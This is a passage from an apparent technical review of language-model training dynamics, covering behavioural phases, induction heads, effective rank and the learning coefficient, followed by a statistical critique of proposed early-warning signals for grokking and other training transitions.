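A plausible explanation for the high agreement at step 256 is that every run can learn the same word frequencies from the data. To find out what models learn next, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared more than 1,400 checkpoints with simple rules for predicting words. These rules used the word's overall frequency (unigram probability), its probability given the previous one to four words ($n$-gram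 probability), and the similarity in meaning between the word and its context, measured with fixed word vectors.

The correlation between the models' log-probabilities and the $n$-gram log-probabilities peaked for one $n$ after another, starting with $n=1$, as Chang and colleagues had found for a single kind of model. Michaelov and colleagues then predicted each model's log-probability by linear regression from unigram probability, 5-gram probability and similarity together, which separates the contributions of the three. They describe three phases:

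- The weight on unigram probability rises steeply from about zero, and the weight on similarity rises with it.
- The weight on unigram probability falls while the weight on 5-gram probability rises.
- All the weights change more slowly and begin to level off.

At the peak of the unigram weight, the three rules explained 86 to 98 percent of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. The share then fell but stayed at 50 percent or more for the rest of training, even in the largest models. Those models moved further from word frequencies than small ones did, and their benchmark scores were already rising while the rules explained less of the variance.

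To see whether the phases depend on the architecture, Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 small models of their own: six transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models. Mamba and RWKV don't use ordinary attention, but all three architectures went through the same phases. The order of the phases therefore probably depends more on the task of predicting text than on the details of the network, though the Mamba and RWKV runs lasted only 4,000 steps.

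From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of these 18 models had correlations of at least 0.93 with one another, across both seeds and architectures. This is compatible with the sharp divergence that Fehlauer and colleagues found, because a correlation can stay high while the predictions move apart. If losses on different words have a standard deviation of 3 nats, a correlation of 0.93 still allows two runs to differ by about 1.1 nats on a typical word. The correlation is high largely because some words are much easier than others for every model to predict. The correlation also leaves out the probabilities of all the words that did not occur. Fehlauer and colleagues chose KL divergence partly because two models that predict word frequencies at different temperatures would have a correlation near 1 despite making different predictions.

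Differences in timing could also cause a temporary divergence. If two runs learned the same things in the same order, but one was 100 steps ahead, they would disagree most when both were changing fastest and agree again later. The phases of different seeds lined up closely in Michaelov and colleagues' results, so timing is unlikely to explain all of the divergence. Comparing one run at step 1,000 with another at several nearby steps would show how much timing explains, but the released Pythia checkpoints are too far apart for this.

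### Induction heads as a test case

Transformers go through one early transition that is visible in the loss, and it can be used to test measures meant to detect hidden ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studies attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A occurs again, an *induction head* raises the probability of B. This takes two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token to the next position. The second, which is the induction head itself, uses that information to find the position after the earlier A and raises the probability of the token there.

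Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, the loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gap widened to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also had a small bump in this window, the only one in the run, where it fell more steeply than just before or after.

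The loss fell on some tokens and rose on others. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the loss on the end of "Dursleys" fell because the name had already occurred. The loss on "Potter" in "Mrs Potter" rose because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The bump in the average is the net effect of such changes, which partly cancelled.

To follow the whole set of changes, Olsson and colleagues recorded each checkpoint's loss on 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and plotted the checkpoints along the two directions in which these losses varied most. The path of each model with more than one layer turned sharply in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed neither the turn nor the bump.

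The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strongest for small models. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could see which token came before each position. One-layer models then did learn to use context this way, and two-layer models learned it earlier than usual. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all the benefit from context. For the large models, the evidence is that induction heads appear around the same time as the improvement, measured at only about 15 checkpoints.

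*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes an even clearer case in a small artificial task, in which the network must copy the correct one of two labels in its context. At first, the network picked one of the two at random. Its loss then dropped suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed.

A useful detector should therefore respond to this transition in models with two or more layers and show no response in one-layer models. The per-token loss method meets both requirements. The divergence between seeds changes at about the right time in Pythia, but the transition may not be the cause, and the one-layer case is untested. Pythia processes about 2 million tokens per step, so 2.5 to 5 billion tokens correspond to steps 1,250 to 2,500. The runs stop diverging near step 2,000, and Fehlauer and colleagues found that the models' use of long contexts improved at the same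 point. They suggest that induction heads may stabilise training. However, the end of learning-rate warm-up, at step 1,430, falls in the same range and could also explain the change. Olsson and colleagues had checked that no scheduled change in the learning rate coincided with the transition in their own models. Training one-layer models with several seeds would separate the two explanations. If those runs also began to reconverge near step 2,000, induction heads could not be the reason.

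Arnold and colleagues could not have run this test with their checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart. The window contains only one or two of them, and any signal from it merges with the large peak at the start of training.

### Effective rank

Measures taken inside the network offer another check on the timing. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, examined the hidden state from which a model predicts the next token. They collected these states for thousands of texts and calculated how the variation among them is divided between perpendicular directions. If direction $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the variance, the *effective rank* is

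$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38, because the second direction hardly counts.

In the Pythia and OLMo-2 models, the effective rank fell quickly at first, then grew two- to threefold, then declined again, while the loss fell almost without interruption. As the rank grew, the models' probabilities for answers to trivia questions came to resemble those of an $n$-gram model with variable context length, most closely towards the end of the growth. Most of the improvement in answering the trivia questions came later, as the rank declined. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions rose during both the growth and the later decline.

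The first fall in rank coincided with the warm-up of the learning rate. In Pythia, the warm-up covers the uniform phase, the sharp convergence and two thirds of the sharp divergence between seeds, so the phases of the two measures do not match one to one. The early fall fits other evidence, since models that predict only word frequencies need few directions, and Li and colleagues saw the same repetitive output at this stage that Gopalani and Hu described.

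*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports related phases in models trained on numerical time series. Models that started from random weights went through the collapse and the expansion, while models that had already learned language skipped the collapse. This suggests that the collapse depends on a model's initial weights, and that warm-up does not cause it in every network.

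Effective rank can change a lot with little effect on behaviour. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, its accuracy on the science questions went from 84 to 85 percent. Accuracy fell to 23 percent, about chance for four options, when they kept only those ten. The model therefore didn't need the directions that weigh most in the effective rank to answer these questions.

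Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a simple linear model trained with cross-entropy. The final decline disappeared when all classes were equally common, or when the hidden state had as many dimensions as there were classes. Language models meet both conditions for the decline, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. Li and colleagues describe their evidence about abilities in real models as mainly correlational.

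Li and colleagues measured effective rank in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model during later stages of training, as it learned from example answers, then from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then from rewards for answers that a program could check. Effective rank rose steadily in the first two stages and fell steadily in the third, with no sudden change within any stage. After the third stage, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256, so its answers had probably become less varied.

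### The local learning coefficient

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, measured how freely the weights could move without raising the loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the minimum. For small $\epsilon$, up to a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\epsilon)\propto\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

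and $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient*. With one weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the loss stays below $\epsilon$ as long as $w$ is within $\sqrt\epsilon$ of zero, so $\lambda=1/2$. With a loss of $w^4$, the valley is flatter and $\lambda=1/4$. A lower coefficient means more freedom, and Hoogland and colleagues also interpret it as a simpler model. They estimated it by letting the weights wander at random near each checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rose on average. Strictly, the definition applies only at a minimum of the loss, which a checkpoint in the middle of training is not.

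They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, and divided its training at the plateaus of the estimated coefficient.

| Steps | Changes in the model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common sequences of three and four tokens and starts to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop; the coefficient falls |
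| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and the use of context improves |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

This model learned to use short contexts first and formed induction heads later, the same order as in the other studies, but the step numbers differ. Its induction heads formed after step 8,500, while Pythia's formed near step 2,000 if the link to reconvergence is right. Differences in batch size, learning rate and model size could all contribute, and no simple conversion corrects for them. Michaelov and colleagues found that models trained with about 0.5 million tokens per step generally went through the phases in fewer steps than Pythia did with 2 million, so counting tokens instead of steps would widen the gap between those models and Pythia.

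Finding stages with the restricted loss of Nanda and colleagues requires knowing what the model is learning. Hoogland and colleagues found their stages without that knowledge, but they looked for matching changes in behaviour only after they had the boundaries. With enough measures, one could probably find something that changes between almost any two steps. Repeated runs with other seeds had similar boundaries, which is stronger support for the stages.

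They also trained a small transformer to estimate a linear relation from examples in its context. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the coefficient fell and many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero. The model kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. A loss averaged over typical sequences would show only the improvement.

### How axes and spacing change the picture

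Fehlauer and colleagues used checkpoints at step 0, at each doubling from step 1 to 512, and at each doubling from step 1,000 to 128,000, and plotted them on a logarithmic axis. The table gives the width of each phase on that axis (measured from step 1) and on a linear axis.

| Phase | Steps | Width on a logarithmic axis | Width on a linear axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | up to 16 | 24% | 0.01% |
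| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | 24% | 0.2% |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | 17% | 1.4% |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 to 128,000 | 35% | 98.4% |

On a linear axis, the first three phases would be too narrow to read. The logarithmic axis makes them visible but makes their slopes hard to compare. The sharp divergence looks slightly narrower than the sharp convergence, although it lasts seven times as many steps.

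Checkpoint spacing can change the shape of a curve even if the axis stays the same. Suppose a model has two possible tokens and its raw score grows as the logarithm of the step, with no sudden changes. For simplicity, suppose also that the Fisher information stays at 0.25. The KL divergence from each checkpoint to the next is then as follows.

| Starting step | Next checkpoint 1,000 steps later | Next checkpoint at twice the step |
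|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 10,000 | 0.0011 | 0.060 |
| 100,000 | 0.000012 | 0.060 |

If checkpoints are equally spaced, the model seems to change sharply at the start and then stop changing, whereas it seems to change at a constant rate when the spacing doubles each time. Smooth learning would therefore also produce a large peak at the start of an equally spaced series, like the peak Arnold and colleagues found.

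Doubling the step number from one checkpoint to the next also limits how precisely we can date a late transition. With no checkpoint between steps 64,000 and 128,000, a change that takes 100 steps near step 70,000 would look the same as one that takes the whole interval. Even the evidence for the sharp divergence between seeds comes from only four checkpoints, at steps 256, 512, 1,000 and 2,000.

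The time axis affects automatic methods as well as plots. Hoogland and colleagues look for plateaus by differentiating the learning coefficient with respect to the logarithm of the step $t$, and

$$\frac{d\lambda}{d\log t}=t\,\frac{d\lambda}{dt}.$$

An exact plateau has zero slope whether the step axis is linear or logarithmic. But they accept any slope below a small threshold, and on a logarithmic axis the curve must be ten times flatter per step at step 10,000 than at step 1,000 to pass. The same rule on a linear axis would find fewer plateaus early in training and more late.

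Reducing many dimensions to two can also create apparent jumps. When Kishino and colleagues plotted Pythia's training in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar points close together, some paths appeared to jump across the plot. The obvious jumps disappeared in three dimensions.

Stretching the time axis can change how steep a curve looks, but it can't turn a rise into a fall. The switch from convergence to divergence between seeds would therefore appear on any time axis, though the available checkpoints place it only somewhere between steps 128 and 512.

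## Tests of whether such signals give advance warning

Working out when a transition happened is easier than predicting one during a run. Some signals, such as the restricted loss of Nanda and colleagues, can only identify a transition afterwards, because computing them requires the finished network. Other signals change at the same time as the model. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025), researchers trained networks on modular addition and switched off random units during testing. The variance in test accuracy that this caused peaked at checkpoints in the middle of grokking.

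An *early warning* must be available before the change begins, and it must predict the change better than chance on runs other than those used to find it. In the modular-addition experiments, a refitted output layer became accurate thousands of updates before the network did. But all 20 networks recovered, so the experiments could not show whether the refitted layer's accuracy distinguishes networks that recover from those that don't.

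*What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (November 2026) compares grokking transformers with control runs that had no weight decay and did not grok. One statistic, computed from the recorded size of the weights, dipped more deeply in every grokking run than in any control, at least for some settings of the estimator. The comparison covers the period when held-out accuracy was already rising, so it links the dip to grokking but does not show that the dip gives advance warning. In one task, the time between fitting the training set and the rise in held-out accuracy was too short for even one complete measurement window.

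### Slow recovery before a tipping point

Much of the theory of early warnings comes from ecology, where Marten Scheffer and colleagues drew wide attention to *critical slowing down* in a 2009 review. A system close to losing its stable state recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. A simple case is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=a-x^2,$$

which has a stable state at $x=\sqrt a$ when $a$ is positive. A small disturbance from that state shrinks at the rate $2\sqrt a$. At $a=1$ the rate is 2, at $a=0.01$ it is 0.2, and at $a=0$ the stable state disappears. A point like this, where a stable state appears, vanishes or loses its stability, is a *bifurcation*.

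If a system is already noisy, slow recovery can be detected without disturbing the system on purpose. When recovery is slow, the effects of successive random pushes accumulate, so the variance rises. Each value also stays closer to the one before it, which raises the *autocorrelation*, the correlation between successive measurements. *Tipping Cascades in a Multi-patch System with Noise and Spatial Coupling* describes rising variance and autocorrelation as commonly used warning signals that have worked in experiments.

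The same calculation applies to a weight that fluctuates around a minimum of the loss. Let $x$ be its distance from the minimum, $h$ the curvature there, $\eta$ the learning rate and $s$ the size of the noise in the gradient. One step of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta h)\,x_t-\eta s\,\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is random with variance 1. The autocorrelation is $1-\eta h$, and the variance settles at

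$$\frac{\eta s^2}{h(2-\eta h)}.$$

| Learning rate $\eta$ | Curvature $h$ | Autocorrelation | Variance (with $s=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 2.56 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.026 |

The second row shows critical slowing down, in which the valley has become flatter and both the variance and the autocorrelation have risen. In the third row only the learning rate has fallen, yet the autocorrelation has risen just as much. Most training runs lower the learning rate as they go, so a rising autocorrelation alone is weak evidence of an approaching transition. Here the variance falls, which would show that the alarm is false.

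These signals can fail even in the systems for which ecologists developed them. Disturbances fade slowly only along one particular combination of variables, and a measurement that hardly depends on that combination will not show the slowing. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found fairly simple ecological models that collapse without the usual signals for this kind of reason. A network has millions of weights, so a word count or an average loss could easily miss the combination that matters. Conversely, Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show warning signals although they have no critical transitions. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, note that the strength of the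 signals in physical systems also depends partly on how fast the transition occurs.

### Jumps over a barrier

Some systems change state although their stability has not weakened at all. Picture a ball in a valley that is shaken at random. Most shakes are too weak, but eventually a run of pushes in the same direction carries it over the ridge into the next valley. If the ridge has height $\Delta U$ and the noise has strength $D$, the average wait is roughly proportional to

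$$e^{\Delta U/D}.$$

Raising $\Delta U/D$ from 5 to 10 makes the wait about 150 times as long. The valley's shape doesn't change during the wait, so the ball keeps recovering from ordinary pushes at the same rate, and neither variance nor autocorrelation trends upwards. The process is also memoryless, so after 10,000 steps without a jump, a jump in the next 100 steps is exactly as likely as it was at the start.

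*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that grokking works this way. In its minimal model, the noise comes from the random choice of training batches, and its strength is proportional to the learning rate $\eta$ divided by the batch size $B$. The logarithm of the escape time should therefore grow in proportion to $B/\eta$. If that is right, researchers could control how long grokking takes on average but could not predict when a particular jump will happen.

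The scatter between seeds can help show whether a transition is memoryless, because the waiting times of a memoryless process have a standard deviation equal to their mean. The grokking runs in *Feature Lottery?* varied much less than that. With a weight decay of 1.0, three runs grokked after 8,900 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 864. Across all the settings in that paper, the standard deviation was at most about a third of the mean. These runs also used the whole training set at every step, so there was no batch noise to push them over a barrier. Their escape looks more like steady exponential growth away from a saddle, which a researcher could in principle track and extrapolate. These standard deviations are rough estimates, though, because each setting had only three seeds.

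Hong and Hong interpret their transition in generated text as a barrier crossing, and they also suggest that statistics like theirs could warn of coming abilities in larger models. These ideas are hard to reconcile if noise drove the crossing, because there would then be no reason to expect a warning. The timing of a noise-driven crossing should also vary widely between seeds, but they report the same 20-step band in all five. A barrier that shrinks during training could produce such regular timing, and it might also produce critical slowing down, but their measures would not necessarily detect the slowing. Their index of dispersion compares windows of text from a single checkpoint, whereas critical slowing down concerns fluctuations from one step to the next. To look for it, they could count correct words at every step, remove the trend, and track the variance and autocorrelation of the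 remainder. Their current signals change in the same steps that define the transition, so they give no advance warning.

### Selected runs and rare events

Researchers often look for a warning by examining the part of a run just before a known transition. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor’s Fallacy*, showed that this can lead them to confuse how often a signal precedes a transition with how often a transition follows the signal. The prosecutor's fallacy is a similar mistake made in court, where the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent is confused with the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence.

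One study simulated systems that changed state purely by chance, selected the ones that had changed, and found that common warning statistics gave too many false positives. The selected runs are not typical of the systems that produced them. Like a ball that has just crossed a ridge, a system that has just jumped must have moved mostly uphill shortly before, so a record that ends at the jump can contain a drift that looks like growing instability. Boettiger's notebook (2012), *prosecutor's fallacy initial look*, describes a preliminary version with 1,000 simulated systems, of which 129 jumped although none was approaching a bifurcation. A method based on an explicit model of the system found no warning in those 129. The trend in variance ranged from strongly downward to strongly upward, both in systems that jumped and in those that did not.

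Boettiger and Hastings point out that experiments with replicates avoid the problem. Ecologists can rarely run such experiments, but someone training small networks can repeat a run with as many seeds as the budget allows and include the runs in which no transition occurs. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* adds that simulation studies judge their signals after the outcome is known, whereas a wildlife manager has to act before then. A developer deciding whether to continue an expensive training run must also act before the outcome is known.

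Even with every run included, rare events make alarms unreliable. Suppose that a researcher divides training into 10,000 windows and that 100 of them come just before a transition. A signal that detects 90 percent of these gives 90 true alarms. If it also goes off in 5 percent of the other 9,900 windows, there are 495 false ones. The probability that an alarm is true is then

$$\frac{0.9\times0.01}{0.9\times0.01+0.05\times0.99}\approx0.15.$$

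| Share of windows before a transition | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 50% | 5% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

The last row resembles a laboratory study in which half of the examples come from just before a transition. The same signal looks excellent in that row but poor in the first. Over a long run, false alarms are almost certain. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per window, 99 independent windows have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one.

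A signal that precedes every event can still give false alarms. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* found that variability rose before every known crash in the market records it examined, but that seven other strong rises were not followed by a crash. Hong and Hong suggest that a plateau or a temporary rise in errors may signal a coming breakthrough, and that engineers should hesitate before stopping such a run. To act on this, an engineer would need to know how many plateaus and temporary rises are not followed by a breakthrough.

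### Loss oscillations as a forecast of grokking

Grokking is the usual test case because the delay before generalization often lasts thousands of steps. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) wanted to identify runs likely to grok without waiting that long. They trained small two-layer transformers on tasks such as addition modulo 97, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they measured how strongly the training loss oscillated over the first 400 steps, essentially by taking its variance after filtering out the slow trend. They then compared a map of these values with a map of validation accuracy at step 10,000.

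The two maps looked similar, and Notsawo and colleagues propose the oscillations as a low-compute indicator of whether a run will generalise. In one of their examples, the network fitted its training data before step 300 and generalised at about step 7,000, so a forecast at step 400 would have come about 6,600 steps ahead. But they judged the similarity by looking at the maps and gave no hit rate or false-alarm rate for the indicator.

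The learning rate and weight decay could also explain the result. Each point on both maps is a particular combination of the two, and both affect oscillation as well as generalisation, so these settings alone might predict the outcome just as well. Training many seeds at one setting, where some grok in time and others don't, would show whether the oscillations add any predictive information.

The 10,000-step cutoff also matters, because a network that succeeds after it is counted as a failure. In *Feature Lottery?*, networks with a weight decay of 0.1 all grokked, but only after about 147,000 steps on average.

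### A ratio that crosses its threshold in every run

The main signal in *Feature Lottery?* comes from a small clustering model attached to the network's hidden states, which it observes without influencing training. All the cluster centres start at the same point. A number $\beta$, the precision, sets how narrow the clusters are. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the hidden states along their widest direction, the centres stay together as long as $\beta$ is below

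$$\beta_c=\frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

When the precision $\beta$ exceeds a critical value $\beta_c$, the centres' shared position becomes unstable and they begin to separate. With a variance of 4, for example, $\beta_c$ is 0.25. The signal is the ratio $\beta/\beta_c$, which can be computed without labels.

In the grokking experiments, the ratio passed 1 within the first 60 steps of all 15 runs, thousands of steps before most of them grokked. Three of the runs had no weight decay and did not grok within 50,000 steps. An alarm based on the crossing would therefore be right in 12 of 15 runs, the same score as predicting grokking every time. The final ratio was higher in the three runs that did not grok than in those that did.

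The timing of the crossing does not predict when a network will grok either. When the share of examples used for training rose from 30 to 50 percent, the ratio crossed later, at step 54 on average instead of 37, but the networks grokked much sooner, after 1,250 steps instead of 8,900. The paper argues that the ratio and the weight decay together predict both whether and roughly when a network will grok. But the ratio crossed at step 36 or 37 regardless of weight decay, so the prediction in that experiment depends entirely on the weight decay, which the researcher knows before the run begins.

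### An alarm based on curvature

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tested a more precise alarm. The signal, called the *commutator defect*, measures whether the order of two updates matters. Starting from the same weights, take one gradient step on batch $A$ and then one on batch $B$, and compare the result $\theta_{AB}$ with the result of the opposite order, $\theta_{BA}$:

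$$\mathcal D=\frac{\|\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\|}{\|\eta g_A\|\,\|\eta g_B\|},$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients. If the loss had no curvature, the order would make no difference and $\mathcal D$ would be zero. The alarm goes off when the median of five measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level.

Xu introduced this rule in earlier work on modular arithmetic and then applied it unchanged to two new tasks, which is a strength of the study. One task, SCAN, is to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The other, Dyck, is to give the nesting depth of each bracket in a sequence. Xu counted a network as having grokked when its test accuracy stayed at 98 percent or more for three evaluations in a row. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The alarm came 800 to 112,000 steps before grokking in 11 of them and missed the other. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs grokked,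 and Xu's table shows that the alarm came 200 to 65,000 steps earlier in all 15.

Xu also fitted the lead time on SCAN to a power of the grokking time, with an exponent of 1.18 and an $R^2$ of 0.990, and concluded that slower runs give proportionally earlier warning. A comparison added for this report replaces the alarm with a timer that always goes off at step 1,000. For the same 11 runs, the timer's lead times follow a power law with an exponent of 1.21 and an $R^2$ of 0.985. The timer would also have gone off before all 27 grokking events in the two tasks, including the one that the defect missed. Any signal that reliably appeared early in training would therefore produce long lead times and a close power-law fit.

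A useful alarm should at least say something about the date. Six of Xu's Dyck runs suggest that this one does not.

| Learning rate | Alarm at step | Grokking at step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| 0.0001 | 9,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 4,400 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 7,500 |

At the lower learning rate, the earliest alarm came in the run that grokked last. At the higher rate, every alarm came at step 200, although the slowest run took more than twice as long to grok as the fastest.

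The false-alarm rate is the largest gap in the evidence. Xu's tables of alarm steps leave out the two runs that didn't grok. In the earlier arithmetic experiments, the curvature measure grew 30- to 50-fold in controls that never generalised, well past the tenfold rise required by the alarm's first criterion. Those controls would count as false alarms only if they also passed the fixed level of 20. A rise in such controls would not be surprising, because gradients tend to shrink whenever a network memorises its training set, and smaller gradients can raise the measure. The difference between the two orders is proportional to the curvature times the size of a gradient, but the formula divides it by two gradient sizes. If the gradients shrink tenfold and the curvature stays the same, the measure therefore grows tenfold.

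Xu's interventions are stronger evidence that the geometry matters. Suppressing the part of each update outside the directions of earlier training delayed or prevented grokking in all three tasks. However, even if grokking requires movement outside those directions, the same movement could also occur in runs that never grok.

### Spectral gaps and spectral entropy

In a later paper, *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu (2026) looked at the weight updates themselves, finding the perpendicular directions along which the last 10 to 30 updates are strongest. If the strengths along these directions are 10, 9, 3 and 2, the largest ratio between neighbours is 9 to 3, so the *spectral gap* comes after the second direction. Xu theorizes that transitions occur when this gap opens or collapses.

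Xu reports that changes in the gap preceded every observed grokking event, and gives the counts as 24 of 24 runs with weight decay and 1 of 24 without. The runs without weight decay are weaker controls than they appear, because they differ from the others in a setting that the researcher chose. If the counts are of networks that grokked, predicting grokking whenever there is weight decay would be right in 47 of 48 runs without measuring the gap. The theory also counts two opposite movements as a signal. In a 51-million-parameter language model, the gap rose, levelled off and then collapsed, so a long enough run would usually contain some movement that qualifies. In a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, the shift in the gap coincided with a plateau in the loss instead of preceding it.

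*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) divides the logarithm of the hidden states' effective rank by its largest possible value. The result is 1 when the variance is spread evenly over all directions and 0 when it is all in one direction. With 128 directions, a value of 0.61 corresponds to an effective rank of about 19.

In all ten seeds of a one-layer transformer learning modular arithmetic, the measure fell below about 0.609 before the network grokked, on average 1,020 steps earlier. Truong and colleagues note that ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69 percent. They estimated the threshold from these same experiments, and it was 0.655 for a task that involves combining permutations, so someone monitoring a new task would not know which threshold to use. They also found that the measure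 collapsed in simpler networks without attention that never grokked, so a fall can be a false alarm.

Truong and colleagues went further than most by forecasting the time remaining until grokking. Their formula explained 54 percent of the variance in that time. The forecasts came 12,370 steps ahead on average, with a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 6,000 steps. A typical forecast therefore ranges from about 6,400 to 18,400 steps, which is informative but too wide for close planning. They also report an average error of 4.1 percent, which almost certainly does not refer to the remaining time, since 4.1 percent of 12,370 steps is only about 500.

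In their most convincing experiment, they mixed the hidden states of different examples, which prevented the collapse and delayed grokking by 5,020 steps on average. When they also held the size of the weights to its normal course, the delay was 8,304 steps in the 28 of 30 runs that still grokked. This supports a causal role for the hidden states, though mixing them could also slow learning in other ways.

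### Tests outside grokking

*Feature Lottery?* also applied its ratio to DINO, which trains an image network without labels by having it match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself. In one run, a change to the training method gradually damaged the network. The ratio diverged from a healthy run's at epoch 2, and the accuracy of the network's image clusters diverged at epoch 10. The damaged run finished at about 25 percent accuracy, compared with 55 percent for the healthy run.

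In another run, a smaller batch size also made the ratio depart at epoch 2, but this network finished at about 70 percent, the best result of the set. An engineer who took the signal as a warning would have stopped this run. The signal showed that training had changed course, but not whether the change was for better or worse. The researchers acknowledge that they ran one seed per condition and chose the thresholds after seeing the results. Without several healthy runs, we also can't tell how often an ordinary change of seed would make the ratio cross the same threshold.

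The paper's clearest forecast is of which individual features will end up selective for one part of speech. These features come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a language model's hidden states as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The paper scored each feature by how consistently it responded to one part of speech. Scores after 1,000 of 20,000 training steps had a correlation of 0.41 with final scores. The top tenth of features at that point finished with an average score of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth, across three seeds. The forecast became possible only after an early transition, near step 261 in one run, and it does not predict when another transition will come.

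*Leap+Verify* (McEntire, 2026) monitors training as it runs but does not try to predict transitions. Every 50 steps, McEntire compared a model's hidden states for 100 fixed sentences and classified training as chaotic, transitional or stable according to how much those states had changed. He did this to skip steps by extrapolating the weights when training was regular enough. In the stable periods of a 124-million-parameter model, linear extrapolation five steps ahead lowered the validation loss 24 percent of the time. McEntire checked the loss before accepting any extrapolation, so a bad one added only one extra evaluation.

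The boundary between the chaotic and transitional periods fell within 50 steps of the same training step in all five seeds. But all the runs used the same learning-rate schedule, which could have set the boundary by itself. Repeating the runs with a longer warm-up would show whether the boundary moves.

### How a lead can appear without a forecast

A measured lead time depends on the thresholds the researcher chooses. Suppose a feature measure and test accuracy both follow the same S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-(t-10{,}000)/500})$, where $t$ is the training step. The measure reaches 10 percent at about step 8,900, and accuracy reaches 99 percent at about step 12,300. With these thresholds, the measure appears to lead accuracy by about 3,400 steps, even though the two curves are identical.

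Truong and colleagues date grokking from when accuracy reaches 99 percent, and Xu from when it holds at 98 percent over three evaluations, so part of the lead times reported above could be the time accuracy takes to rise. Dating grokking from the first clear rise above chance would remove that part. A measure that still changes first may be tracking the solution as it grows, which is useful but differs from predicting a change that has not begun.

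Smoothing can also make a signal appear earlier than it occurred. A moving average centred on each step uses later data, so with a window of 1,000 steps it begins to rise 500 steps before a sudden jump. Arnold and colleagues' comparison of checkpoints also needs later data, which limits its use as a live alarm. With six checkpoints on each side and a spacing of 1,000 steps, the score for a given point is available only 5,500 steps later. They designed the method to find transitions afterwards, and the delay doesn't matter for that use.

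The more measures a study follows, the more likely it is that one of them will bend shortly before a transition by coincidence. If 20 unrelated measures each bend sharply once, at a random time in a run of 10,000 steps, the chance that at least one bends in the 1,000 steps before a transition is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88 percent. Requiring the same measure to do so in three independent seeds cuts the expected number of such coincidences to 0.02. Repeating the run helps less if the seeds share a learning-rate schedule, because the schedule can make an irrelevant measure bend at the same step every time.

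In Xu's work, one signal preceded grokking on two tasks but not on a third. On modular arithmetic and Dyck, the weights first moved mostly along one direction, then spread out over more directions before the network grokked. In one Dyck run, the spreading began 2,300 steps before grokking. On SCAN, the weight movement was still becoming more concentrated while the network grokked.

### A fair test

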